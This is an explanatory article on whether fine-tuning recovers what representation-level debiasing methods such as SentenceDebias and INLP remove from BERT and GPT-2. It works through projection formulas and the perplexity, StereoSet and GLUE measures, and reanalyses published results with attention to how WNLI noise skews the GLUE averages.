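# Does fine-tuning restore what debiasing removes from a language model?

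## What representation-level debiasing removes and how the damage is measured

Language models learn stereotypes from their training text. For example, a model with a gender bias gives "she" a higher probability than "he" when filling the gap in "___ is a nurse". Debiasing is the attempt to weaken such associations. Representation-level debiasing does this by changing the vectors that a model computes for text, usually by deleting the part that encodes a protected attribute such as gender, race or religion.

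Such a deletion could easily remove useful information too. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) found that most debiased models predicted text worse than the original models, but scored about as well on language-understanding tasks after being fine-tuned on them. They conjectured that fine-tuning helps a model relearn what debiasing removed. Judging that conjecture requires knowing what the methods delete and what the scores can detect.

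### How a direction can carry gender

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. In the base version of BERT, a Google model that most of this research uses, each vector has 768 numbers. Averaging the last layer's token vectors gives a vector for the whole sentence.

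A direction in the space can represent gender even though no single one of the 768 numbers does. The classic demonstration used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction, and the dot product of any other word's vector with it measures how far that word lies towards either end. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations this way. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist came out at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and philosopher near the "he" end, although neither the spelling nor the definition of these words specifies a gender.

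If gender lies along a direction, one can subtract the part of a vector that points that way. This is a projection, and the two main methods in the debate differ mostly in how they find the directions.

### SentenceDebias

In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) start with pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as man and woman or father and mother. For religion, they use triples such as synagogue, church and mosque. Because BERT gives the same word a different vector in every sentence, they collect natural sentences containing these words instead of relying on the words in isolation. The sentences come from varied sources, including Wikipedia, film reviews and Reddit. They then copy each sentence, replace the word with its partner, and use the model to turn both versions into vectors.

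From each vector one subtracts the average of its pair. What remains is half the difference between the twins, once with a plus sign and once with a minus. Principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions along which a cloud of points spreads most, then yields unit vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ at right angles to one another. They span the bias subspace. The last step subtracts from any new sentence vector $h$ its components along them:

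$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_j)\, v_j$$

Liang and colleagues define the mean inconsistently. Their algorithm uses a separate mean for each pair, while their equation uses the mean of all the male sentences or of all the female ones. Only the pairwise mean isolates gender, because subtracting the group means would cancel the average gap between the two groups before the analysis began. The components would then mostly capture other differences between sentences, such as topic. The number $k$ is a free setting; *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for fairness methods, notes that it is usually one.

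For example, suppose the gender direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1, and "the doctor said he was late" has the vector $h = (2, 1, 5)$. The dot product of $h$ and $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 0 = 2$, so the part of $h$ along $v$ is $2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$. Subtracting it leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6, 5)$. Now suppose the same sentence with "she" has the vector $(0.2, -1.4, 5)$. Its dot product with $v$ is $-1$, so the formula adds $v$, which also gives $(0.8, -0.6, 5)$. The two sentences now have the same vector, as the subtraction intends.

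Debiasing left the third number unchanged but changed the first, which was 2 in one sentence and 0.2 in the other, to 0.8 in both. If the first number also helped to separate, say, talk about hospitals from talk about offices, a classifier that relied on it has lost information unrelated to gender.

### INLP

Iterative Nullspace Projection, or INLP, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It finds its directions by training a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. Such a classifier is a matrix $W$ with one row of weights per class, and its scores are the dot products of those rows with $h$. Any part of $h$ at right angles to all the rows leaves the scores unchanged. The vectors with this property form the nullspace of $W$, and the matrix

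$$P = I - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W$$

sends every vector there. (If the rows are not independent, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse.) Multiplying out gives $WP = W - W = 0$, so the classifier now returns the same scores for every input and is useless.

For an attribute with two values one row $w$ is enough, and the formula shrinks to the one that Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, give for this case:

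$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

With $w = (3, 4, 0)$ and $h = (2, 1, 5)$ from the example, $h \cdot w = 10$ and $w \cdot w = 25$, so $h' = (2, 1, 5) - 0.4 \times (3, 4, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 5)$. This matches the earlier result because $w$ and $v$ point in the same direction.

One round of projection is seldom enough, because a new classifier can often recover the attribute from other directions. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on GloVe word embeddings, where a linear classifier initially sorted words by gender bias with 100% accuracy. Deleting ten directions built by hand from pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced the accuracy to 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP reduced it to 54.4% and 35 rounds to 49.3%.

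The guarantee extends to linear classifiers and no further. A small neural network still recovered gender from the 35-round vectors with 85.0% accuracy. "Removed", in this literature, nearly always means removed from the reach of a linear classifier. (LEACE, a later method, gets the same linear guarantee in a single step.)

INLP also removes dimensions with each round. Each orthogonal projection moves a vector only as far as needed to reach the nullspace, but every round removes one dimension when the attribute has two values, and these losses accumulate. Meade and colleagues trained 80 classifiers for BERT but only 10 for GPT-2, a model that predicts text from left to right, because larger numbers proved unstable for GPT-2. For gender, they sorted sentences into three classes (male words, female words, neither), which gives $W$ three rows, so their 80 rounds could delete as many as 240 of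 BERT's 768 dimensions. SentenceDebias with $k = 1$ deletes one. Based on the number of deleted dimensions alone, one would expect INLP to do far more harm than SentenceDebias.

Both methods remain in use. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies them to a model with eight billion parameters. It changes the last layer's vectors, as the survey by Meade and colleagues did, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

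### Methods that retrain the weights

Tables of debiasing results often list SentenceDebias and INLP beside two methods that work differently. One of them, Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CDA), changes the training text by swapping attribute words. "The doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe" gains a counterpart with "she", and the model trains on the rebalanced text. An early version in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) used a dictionary of pairs such as actor and actress, and left gendered words alone where they refer to a named person, to avoid phrases such as "King Elizabeth". Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) point out in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* that mechanical swapping still turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant", which erodes correct gender information.

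Dropout debiasing raises the rate of dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. It uses no information about gender. BERT's standard dropout rate is 10%. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised it to 15% for attention weights (which govern how strongly each token draws on the others) and 20% for hidden activations, and continued pre-training on Wikipedia. They hypothesized that the interruptions weaken unwanted associations between words, though presumably the interruptions also weaken some wanted ones.

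Both methods change weights throughout the network rather than deleting a direction. Meade and colleagues applied them during an extra phase of training on Wikipedia, which also trained the model further to predict text, so its scores reflect both the debiasing and the extra training. Projection makes it easier to study whether fine-tuning restores what debiasing removes, because we know which directions it removed.

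Some methods fall in between. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) retrain the model with two penalties. The first is on the squared dot product between the vectors of words such as "doctor" and the average vectors of gendered words, and the second is on drift from the original vectors. The first penalty trains the weights toward the right angle that a projection enforces directly. The remaining method in the survey, Self-Debias, adjusts output probabilities while the model generates text and changes neither vectors nor weights, so later training has nothing to repair.

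### Fine-tuning and frozen encoders

A pre-trained model needs further training before it can sort film reviews or detect paraphrases. The usual method is fine-tuning, which Devlin and colleagues established with *BERT* (2018). Researchers add a simple classification layer on top of the model, then train all the weights, including the pre-trained ones, on labelled examples of the task. Meade and colleagues trained for three passes through each task's training data.

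The alternative is to freeze the encoder, which means keeping its weights fixed and training only the new classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues did this to keep a classifier from using gender. They froze the network, applied the projection, and retrained only the last linear layer, so that layer never received an unprojected vector. Researchers can also freeze just some of the layers, as Webster and colleagues did when they froze between 0 and 23 of the 24 layers in BERT-large.

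Whether the encoder is frozen or fine-tuned affects accuracy even without debiasing. When Iskander and colleagues used BERT to predict people's occupations from short biographies, accuracy was 79.9% with a frozen encoder and 85.2% with a fine-tuned one. With debiasing, the choice also determines what can be recovered. A classifier on a frozen encoder can use only what the projection has left, whereas fine-tuning can change what the layers below the projection put into the vectors.

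The order of the two steps also matters, because fine-tuning can only undo damage from debiasing that came before it. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a task and then applied SentenceDebias, whereas Meade and colleagues debiased first.

### Measuring the ability to predict text

Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

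where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in thirty would have a perplexity of 30. Lower is better.

The formula suits GPT-2 but not BERT, a masked model that learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. For such models, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) proposed pseudo-perplexity in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. It is calculated by hiding one token at a time, recording the probability the model gives that token based on all the others, and putting those probabilities into the same formula. Having context on both sides makes the tokens easier to predict, so the values are lower. Before any debiasing, Meade and colleagues measured about 4.5 for BERT and 30.2 for GPT-2, but this difference doesn't show which model is better. Salazar and colleagues add that values are comparable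 only between models with the same vocabulary of tokens. Comparing one model before and after debiasing meets that condition.

The other common measure of damage is the language modelling score, or LM score, from *StereoSet*, a bias test by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020). Its sentences have several possible completions. For example, "Our housekeeper is ..." can continue with "Mexican" (the stereotype), "American" (the anti-stereotype) or "computer" (unrelated). The LM score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates a meaningful completion above the unrelated one, ideally 100. The test's bias measure, the stereotype score, is the percentage in which the model rates the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, ideally 50.

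StereoSet is an intrinsic measure, meaning that it tests the pre-trained model itself; extrinsic measures test for bias in behaviour on a task.

### Why a coin toss passes the bias test

Meade and colleagues warn that a debiased model may improve its stereotype score simply by becoming a worse language model. They give the example of a program that picks completions at random. It chooses the stereotype half the time, so it gets a perfect stereotype score of 50 without modeling language at all.

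Even a partial loss of language ability can make a model look less biased, so a bias score means little without a measure of ability. Suppose a model has a stereotype score of 60 and an LM score of 84, and a crude intervention makes it answer at random in half of all cases. The stereotype score falls to 55, which looks as if half the bias had gone. But the LM score, for which chance is also 50, falls to 67, which shows that the model has lost language ability.

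StereoSet combines the LM score (lms) and the stereotype score (ss) into one number, $\mathrm{icat} = \mathrm{lms} \times \min(\mathrm{ss}, 100 - \mathrm{ss})/50$. A perfect model gets 100 and the coin toss gets 50. In the example, icat falls from 67.2 to 60.3, correctly registering a loss.

The LM score can miss serious damage, though, because telling "American" from "computer" is easy, and a model could become much worse at predicting ordinary text before it failed at that. The score's definition also varies. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) computes it from a single choice among all three completions, so random guessing would score about 67 instead of 50.

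### What GLUE contains

Researchers usually measure a model's task performance with GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of nine English tasks assembled from existing datasets. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task. Debiasing papers generally report results on the development sets because the labels of several test sets are private.

| Task | What the model must decide | Metric | Training examples | Development examples |
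|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | Matthews correlation | 8,500 | 1,043 |
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | Accuracy | 67,000 | 872 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 3,700 | 408 |
| QQP | Do two questions from Quora mean the same? | Accuracy and F1 | 364,000 | 40,430 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 7,000 | 1,500 |
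| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | Accuracy | 393,000 | 9,832 |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | Accuracy | 105,000 | 5,463 |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | Accuracy | 2,500 | 277 |
| WNLI | Does the sentence still follow with a name or noun in place of its pronoun? | Accuracy | 634 | 71 |

Matthews correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. GLUE averages the two metrics when a task has two, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the nine task scores.

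Because the overall average weights every task equally, one WNLI example, worth 1.4 points on its task and about 0.16 points on the average, counts as much as some 570 QQP examples. With 71 examples and accuracy near one half, the standard error on WNLI is close to six points, compared with under 0.2 on QQP. WNLI's development set also repeats sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises its training data will get those examples wrong. Kaneko and Bollegala recorded exactly 56.3 on WNLI for the original BERT, the original RoBERTa (a retrained relative of BERT) and many debiased versions. A model gets this score by giving every example the majority answer, which is correct for 40 of the 71.

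The training sets vary just as widely in size, and a larger set gives fine-tuning more opportunity to change a model. Kaneko and Bollegala limited their evaluation to five tasks, which they describe as small-scale, to reduce this effect, though one of the five, SST-2, has 67,000 examples.

### Three explanations

Three explanations are possible when a model predicts text worse after debiasing but keeps its GLUE score. The relearning explanation is that debiasing removed information the tasks need and fine-tuning put it back. The limited-damage explanation is that debiasing removed little that the tasks need, so fine-tuning had little to restore. The insensitive-benchmark explanation is that the damage persists, but too little of GLUE is sensitive to it for the score to fall.

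## The finding to be explained: worse language modelling, nearly unchanged GLUE scores

Meade and colleagues tested their debiased models before and after fine-tuning them on GLUE. They used small versions of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT whose layers share one set of weights).

All of the survey's five methods except Self-Debias produce a model that can be fine-tuned. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned only the gender-debiased models, although the survey also covers race and religion. Each GLUE score is the mean of three runs, but they gave no margins of error, which matters because most of the differences are smaller than two points.

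### Perplexity and GLUE side by side

The survey also gives perplexities for BERT and GPT-2 (pseudo-perplexities for BERT), measured on a tenth of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last column below is the average score on the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI.

| Model | Perplexity | LM score | GLUE | GLUE without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.47 | 84.17 | 77.74 | 82.00 |
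| BERT + CDA | 4.10 | 83.08 | 77.52 | 82.46 |
| BERT + dropout | 4.20 | 83.04 | 76.28 | 81.18 |
| BERT + INLP | 6.15 | 80.63 | 76.76 | 82.24 |
| BERT + SentenceDebias | 4.48 | 84.20 | 77.81 | 82.03 |
| GPT-2 | 30.16 | 91.01 | 73.01 | 76.74 |
| GPT-2 + CDA | 35.34 | 90.36 | 74.21 | 78.21 |
| GPT-2 + dropout | 37.37 | 90.40 | 73.16 | 76.91 |
| GPT-2 + INLP | 42.53 | 91.62 | 73.06 | 77.03 |
| GPT-2 + SentenceDebias | 65.49 | 87.43 | 72.63 | 76.90 |

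SentenceDebias harmed GPT-2 the most, raising its perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5. This means that the geometric mean probability GPT-2 gave to the correct next token fell from 3.3% to 1.5%. Yet after fine-tuning, this model scored 72.63 on GLUE, against 73.01 for the original. INLP raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity from 4.47 to 6.15, equivalent to a fall from 22% to 16% in the probability of the correct token, and its GLUE score fell from 77.74 to 76.76.

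Five of the eight debiased models in the table have clearly worse perplexity than their originals: BERT with INLP, and GPT-2 with each of the four methods. Their GLUE scores changed by −0.99, +1.20, +0.15, +0.05 and −0.38 points, an average of almost zero.

Only four of the eight projected versions of the four models had clearly lost language modelling ability before fine-tuning: BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2 with INLP, and GPT-2 with SentenceDebias. Fine-tuning could have restored something substantial only in those four. SentenceDebias barely changed either of BERT's language modelling figures, and RoBERTa's LM score moved by less than a point under either projection, so the unchanged GLUE scores in those cases need no special explanation.

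The damage to language modelling also does not track the number of deleted directions. INLP's ten rounds, which could delete up to 30 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, raised its perplexity by 41%. SentenceDebias usually deletes a single direction, but it more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity. On BERT, however, INLP caused nearly all the damage.

The two measures of text prediction also conflict at times. Meade and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between perplexity and LM score, but after INLP, GPT-2's LM score rose slightly even though its perplexity went up by 41%. A model can evidently get much worse at predicting the next word and still rank sensible completions above absurd ones. CDA and dropout had the opposite effect on BERT, improving its pseudo-perplexity but lowering its LM score by about a point. Meade and colleagues suggest that the extra training on Wikipedia explains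 the improvement. WikiText-2 also comes from Wikipedia, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of text.

### Seventy-one examples

WNLI's 71 development examples account for the whole apparent loss both in BERT with INLP and in GPT-2 with SentenceDebias.

After INLP, BERT's accuracy on WNLI fell from 43.66% to 32.86%, or from 31 correct answers to about 23. A fall of 10.8 points on one task takes 1.20 points off the nine-task average, which is more than the 0.99 points that BERT lost overall. On the other eight tasks together, it improved. In the order CoLA, MNLI, MRPC, QNLI, QQP, RTE, SST-2 and STS-B, the average change is

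$$\frac{0.17+0.31+0.02-0.04-0.11+1.44-0.07+0.19}{8} = 0.24$$

which takes the eight-task average from 82.00 to 82.24. The gain of 1.44 points on RTE, by far the largest of these changes, amounts to four answers out of 277.

GPT-2 with SentenceDebias follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its WNLI accuracy fell from 43.19% to 38.50%, a difference of about three answers. This lowered the average by 0.52 points, more than the total loss of 0.38. Without WNLI, the average rises from 76.74 to 76.90.

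Those lost answers are poor evidence of lost ability, because a model can score lower on WNLI by memorising its training data. Both original models already scored far below the 56.3% that a model would get by always choosing the majority answer.

Without WNLI, all eight projected models stay within about 0.3 points of their originals, and six of them score higher. These six include all four models that had clearly lost ability before fine-tuning, which gain 0.16 to 0.29 points. None of the three explanations predicts that deleting gender information should make a model better at judging grammar or entailment, so these small rises are probably noise. Even so, the published averages understate the finding, because projection caused no overall loss on these eight tasks.

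### What Meade and colleagues conjectured

Meade and colleagues give two reasons for the nearly unchanged GLUE scores. They hypothesize that debiasing methods "do not damage a model's representations to such a critical extent" that the model cannot do the tasks. They add that "the fine-tuning step also helps the models to relearn essential information" when a method has removed it.

These claims differ because slight damage would leave little to relearn, whereas a model that recovered by relearning may have been severely damaged. The survey's closing discussion mentions only fine-tuning, which it says helps models "to learn and retain essential information". That wording blurs the difference again, because a model can retain only information it still has.

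The survey has no experiment that could distinguish the two, such as scoring the tasks with a frozen encoder or deleting random directions to see whether GLUE scores hold up equally well. Meade and colleagues present their explanation as a conjecture.

The code that Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy released comes with instructions to compute the INLP matrix or the SentenceDebias subspace before running any benchmark, with no step for recomputing it afterwards. The directions these methods remove therefore come from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may change where the model stores gender.

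### When fine-tuning did not restore the score

The pattern does not always hold for CDA and dropout debiasing, the two methods that retrain a model's weights. The clearest exception is ALBERT, whose LM score fell from 89.77 to 77.11 after CDA and to 77.05 after dropout. Chance is 50, so ALBERT lost almost a third of its margin above chance. Meade and colleagues repeated both procedures with three random seeds and got averages of 78.30 and 77.51, so the drop was not due to a single unlucky run.

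Fine-tuning then took the two versions in different directions:

| Model | LM score | CoLA | RTE | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 89.77 | 55.51 | 71.36 | 79.10 |
| ALBERT + CDA | 77.11 | 53.11 | 65.46 | 78.08 |
| ALBERT + dropout | 77.05 | 12.37 | 56.56 | 73.44 |

The CDA version lost only 1.02 points on GLUE and the dropout version lost 5.66. Most of the dropout version's loss comes from CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its score there fell from 55.51 to 12.37. On MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2, the four tasks with the most training data, it stayed within about 0.3 points of the original. A nine-point rise on WNLI offsets part of the dropout version's loss, which is 7.5 points when that task is excluded.

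The CDA version looks like good evidence for relearning, because it recovered most of its task performance from a very poor start. But the dropout version had the same LM score before fine-tuning and did not recover, so the drop in a model's LM score is a bad predictor of how well it will do after fine-tuning.

The mean over three runs also doesn't show what went wrong on CoLA. An average of 12.37 could come from three runs that all learned the task badly, or from two that failed outright, with scores of 0, and one that reached 37.

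ALBERT's poor results probably have little to do with gender. Both debiased versions went through 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia, and the LM score fell by the same amount whether that training used swapped words or extra dropout. Swapping words for race or religion instead of gender gave similar scores, 79.09 and 75.85. The dropout rate was also low, at 5%, compared with 15% to 20% for BERT and RoBERTa. The further training itself is the most likely cause, although BERT and RoBERTa went through the same number of steps and lost about a point at most. ALBERT's results therefore show that fine-tuning can fail to repair a damaged model, but not that it fails to restore information deleted by a projection.

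Dropout caused a smaller CoLA loss in the other masked models, about six points in both BERT and RoBERTa. BERT's pseudo-perplexity had nevertheless improved, so a model can get better at predicting Wikipedia text and worse at a GLUE task. With CDA, GPT-2's CoLA score rose from 29.10 to 37.57, which accounts for most of its 1.20-point gain on GLUE. None of the eight projections lowered CoLA by more than 1.8 points.

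### The same comparison with margins of error

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025; revised 2026) repeats the comparison with more models and methods. Drechsel and Herbold's own method uses gradients, which determine how a model's weights change during training. It learns which weight changes push a model towards "he" or "she", then uses them to even out the two. To compare it with older methods, they used Meade and colleagues' code and fine-tuning settings, except that they tested each model twice per pass through the training data and kept the version with the lowest loss.

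They fine-tuned five models: BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), RoBERTa-large, and GPT-2. The averages in their summary table also include two LLaMA models that they tested without fine-tuning, so only the results for individual models are relevant here. Besides GLUE, they used SuperGLUE, a set of eight harder tasks.

They also estimated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the development examples 1,000 times, with repeats, to see how much the score varies. The margin was between 1.0 and 2.0 points on the overall GLUE score, depending on the model, and between 4.5 and 11.9 points on WNLI alone. The losses of 0.99 and 0.38 points in the earlier survey would fall inside margins of the overall size even with WNLI included.

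GPT-2 gives the cleanest view of the finding. For gender, Drechsel and Herbold obtained:

| Model | LM score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.02 | 71.73 ± 1.08 | 45.49 ± 1.28 |
| GPT-2 + CDA | 90.65 | 73.20 ± 1.25 | 46.76 ± 1.38 |
| GPT-2 + dropout | 90.33 | 71.70 ± 1.15 | 45.94 ± 1.45 |
| GPT-2 + INLP | 91.25 | 71.75 ± 1.13 | 45.78 ± 1.20 |
| GPT-2 + SentenceDebias | 87.43 | 71.46 ± 1.11 | 44.33 ± 1.18 |
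| GPT-2 + LEACE | 90.96 | 71.58 ± 1.07 | 45.83 ± 1.24 |
| GPT-2 + RLACE | 75.66 | 72.31 ± 1.08 | 45.92 ± 1.20 |

RLACE, a successor to INLP, searches for a small projection that leaves as little information as possible for a linear classifier to use. Drechsel and Herbold set it to remove only one direction. GPT-2's LM score fell by 15.4 points, more than a third of its lead over chance, but its GLUE score after fine-tuning was 0.59 points higher than the original model's. No other projection in either study harmed language modelling so much while affecting the GLUE tasks so little. However, the large loss was specific to GPT-2, which accounts for nearly all of RLACE's average LM loss across the seven models. DistilBERT's LM score changed by only 0.07 points.

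RLACE also lowered GPT-2's stereotype score from 62.6 to 53.5, much closer to the ideal of 50 than any other method in the table. But a model that chose at random would also score about 50, so part of that improvement may be due to the language ability the model lost.

The steady SuperGLUE scores are weaker evidence than they look, because some models may not have learned one of the eight tasks, and debiasing can hardly lower the score of a model that has not learned the task. That task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests whether a model can tell if a pronoun refers to a given noun. In a separate experiment, Drechsel and Herbold tried 20 combinations of model, fine-tuning and debiasing on its 104 development examples. Fourteen scored exactly 63.46% and two exactly 36.54%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the fourteen always gave one answer and the two always gave the other.

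The results for race and religion fill a gap that Meade and colleagues left. INLP and SentenceDebias changed GLUE scores by at most 0.7 points in both sizes of BERT, in DistilBERT and in GPT-2. But they also changed these models' LM scores by less than 0.7 points, so there was little visible loss for fine-tuning to reverse.

Drechsel and Herbold sum up their results by remarking that language modelling generally declines under debiasing while "fine-tuned performance on GLUE and SuperGLUE often remains stable". The word "often" is needed because of RoBERTa, where GLUE scores swung widely:

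| RoBERTa-large | Change in LM score | Change in GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| CDA, gender | +0.02 | +1.16 |
| Dropout | −3.74 | −14.16 |
| INLP, religion | −0.83 | −3.95 |
| GRADIEND, Black/White | +0.40 | −5.20 |
| GRADIEND, Christian/Jewish | −0.95 | −9.08 |

Dropout did the most harm here, as it had with ALBERT, lowering the GLUE score from 81.65 to 67.49. The other losses reverse the original pattern, since GLUE scores fell with little change in language modelling. GRADIEND's adjustment for Black and White left RoBERTa slightly better on the LM score but five points worse on GLUE. INLP, a projection, barely changed its LM score but lowered its GLUE score by almost four points.

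Failed training runs may explain some of this. Devlin and colleagues had found that fine-tuning the large version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, and one failed run out of three on a task such as CoLA would lower the GLUE average by about two points. The confidence intervals do not account for that risk, because bootstrapping resamples the test examples but keeps the same three trained models. The margin of ±1.47 around RoBERTa's 67.49 is therefore little help in predicting the score from three new runs.

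## The case that fine-tuning relearns what was removed

The relearning explanation is most plausible for INLP and SentenceDebias, because a projection blocks information without destroying it. Meade and colleagues estimated both projections from the vectors of a model's last layer. The BERT layers that produce those vectors are unchanged, so if a sentence contains "she", they still compute whatever they did before, and the projection only keeps part of the result from the classifier. Fine-tuning could change the layers so that they encode the same information along a direction the projection doesn't remove.

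### Fixed projections and changed weights

CDA and dropout debiasing change a model's weights once, so nothing prevents later training from moving them back. Projection methods, by contrast, "make no updates to the existing model parameters", as Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues write in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*. Drechsel and Herbold class INLP and SentenceDebias as post-processing for this reason, and note that they need "customized handling" when someone uses the model for a task.

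Testing these methods on GLUE therefore requires adding the projection to the model as an extra operation. Meade and colleagues don't specify in the instructions published with their code whether it stays active during fine-tuning. Most likely it does, acting on every vector throughout while all the weights beneath it are free to change. The alternatives make little sense. Without the projection, they would have been fine-tuning the original BERT. If they had added it only afterwards, the model could not have adapted to it, and their conjecture about relearning would not apply to the two projection methods.

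### Training beneath a fixed projection

A one-layer model is enough to show what training can do in this situation. Let a weight matrix $W$ turn an input $x$ into a vector $h = Wx$. A projection $P$ deletes the direction $v$ from $h$, and a classifier with weights $u$ computes the score

$$s = u \cdot PWx$$

If the correct answer is $y$, the error is $e = s - y$. Take $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$ as the loss to minimise. An orthogonal projection is symmetric, so $u \cdot PWx$ equals $(Pu) \cdot Wx$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is

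$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = e\,(Pu)\,x^{\top}$$

A training step subtracts a small multiple $\eta$ of this from $W$. This changes $h$ along $Pu$ for every input, and $Pu$ is at right angles to $v$. Training therefore never changes the component of $h$ along $v$, which $P$ still deletes. But the factor $x^{\top}$ contains the whole input, including the part that $W$ used to send along $v$, so training can write that information into a direction that $P$ keeps.

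For example, let the first number in $x$ be 1 for "she" and −1 for "he", and let the second stand for something unrelated. Suppose the task requires gender, as it does when a model must decide whether a pronoun refers to the king or the queen, so that $y$ is 1 for "she" and −1 for "he". Start with $W$ as the identity matrix, $v = (1, 0)$, $u = (1, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The input $x = (1, 0)$ gives $h = (1, 0)$, which the projection reduces to $(0, 0)$. The score is 0 instead of 1, so $e = -1$. Since $Pu = (0, 1)$, the first step gives

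$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $h = (1, 0.5)$, the projection leaves $(0, 0.5)$, and the score is 0.5. Two more steps on $W$ raise the score to 0.75 and then 0.875. The first number of $h$ is still 1 and the projection still deletes it, but the second number now encodes gender as well. If the encoder were frozen, "she" and "he" would both give $(0, 0)$, and no classifier could tell them apart.

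If we instead multiply $W$ by $P$ only once, before training, and then train without the projection, the gradient becomes $e\,u\,x^{\top}$. A single step gives $h = (0.5, 0.5)$ and a score of 1, so the deleted direction itself comes back.

The example works only if the classifier uses some of what the projection keeps. With $u = (1, 0)$, $Pu$ would be zero and $W$ would never change. But a new classifier starts with random weights, and INLP leaves BERT with at least 528 of its 768 dimensions, so this is not a problem in practice. A real network also has many nonlinear layers, and changing them can alter the component along $v$ as a side effect, but the projection still deletes that component.

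A more important limit is that training on one task improves the vectors only along the direction that the task's classifier uses. A model could therefore recover its score on that task and still predict text as badly as before.

### What a linear projection leaves behind

Fine-tuning may not have to rebuild much, because a projection hides information only from linear classifiers. In *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024) measured what gender information remains in BERT after projection. They fine-tuned BERT on a GLUE task, applied INLP or SentenceDebias, and froze the result. They then trained two predictors to estimate, from a sentence's vector, how stereotypically male or female the occupation in the sentence is. One predictor was a single unit, which can use little beyond linear information. The other had three hidden layers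 of 20 units each.

Always guessing the average gives an error of 0.0197 on this test. On a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews (SST-2), INLP raised the single unit's error from 0.0047 to 0.0154, most of the way to the error from guessing. But the network's error fell from 0.0026 to 0.0011. After fine-tuning on CoLA, INLP did raise the network's error, from 0.0032 to 0.0059, but that is still less than a third of the error from guessing. SentenceDebias made little difference to either predictor's error.

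If information survives in this form, the layers beneath the projection only have to convert it into a form that a linear classifier can use. However, the experiment concerns gender stereotypes, and GLUE tasks may depend on entirely different information from the deleted directions.

### Recovery, fresh learning and a new output layer

People use "relearning" to mean three different things. In recovery, training restores the classifier's access to something the model learned in pre-training. In fresh learning, the model learns the task from the labels, and would have done so even if it had never had the missing information. In refitting, a new output layer adapts to the altered vectors while the encoder stays the same. Only recovery fits the conjecture that fine-tuning restores what debiasing removed.

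A rising score doesn't show whether the network recovered the information or learned it afresh. In the worked example, $W$ initially passed gender on, and the projection blocked it. If $W$ had started as a matrix of zeros, with no gender information to block, the score would still have risen through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Distinguishing recovery from fresh learning would require giving the same training to a network that never had the information and seeing whether it learns as fast.

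Refitting matters because perplexity and GLUE use different output layers. Perplexity is measured with the output layer from pre-training, which had adapted to unprojected vectors, while GLUE always uses a new classifier trained on the projected vectors from the start. Some of the apparent damage to language modelling could therefore come from a mismatch between the projected vectors and the old output layer rather than a loss of information. This might explain how SentenceDebias could double GPT-2's perplexity without changing its GLUE score.

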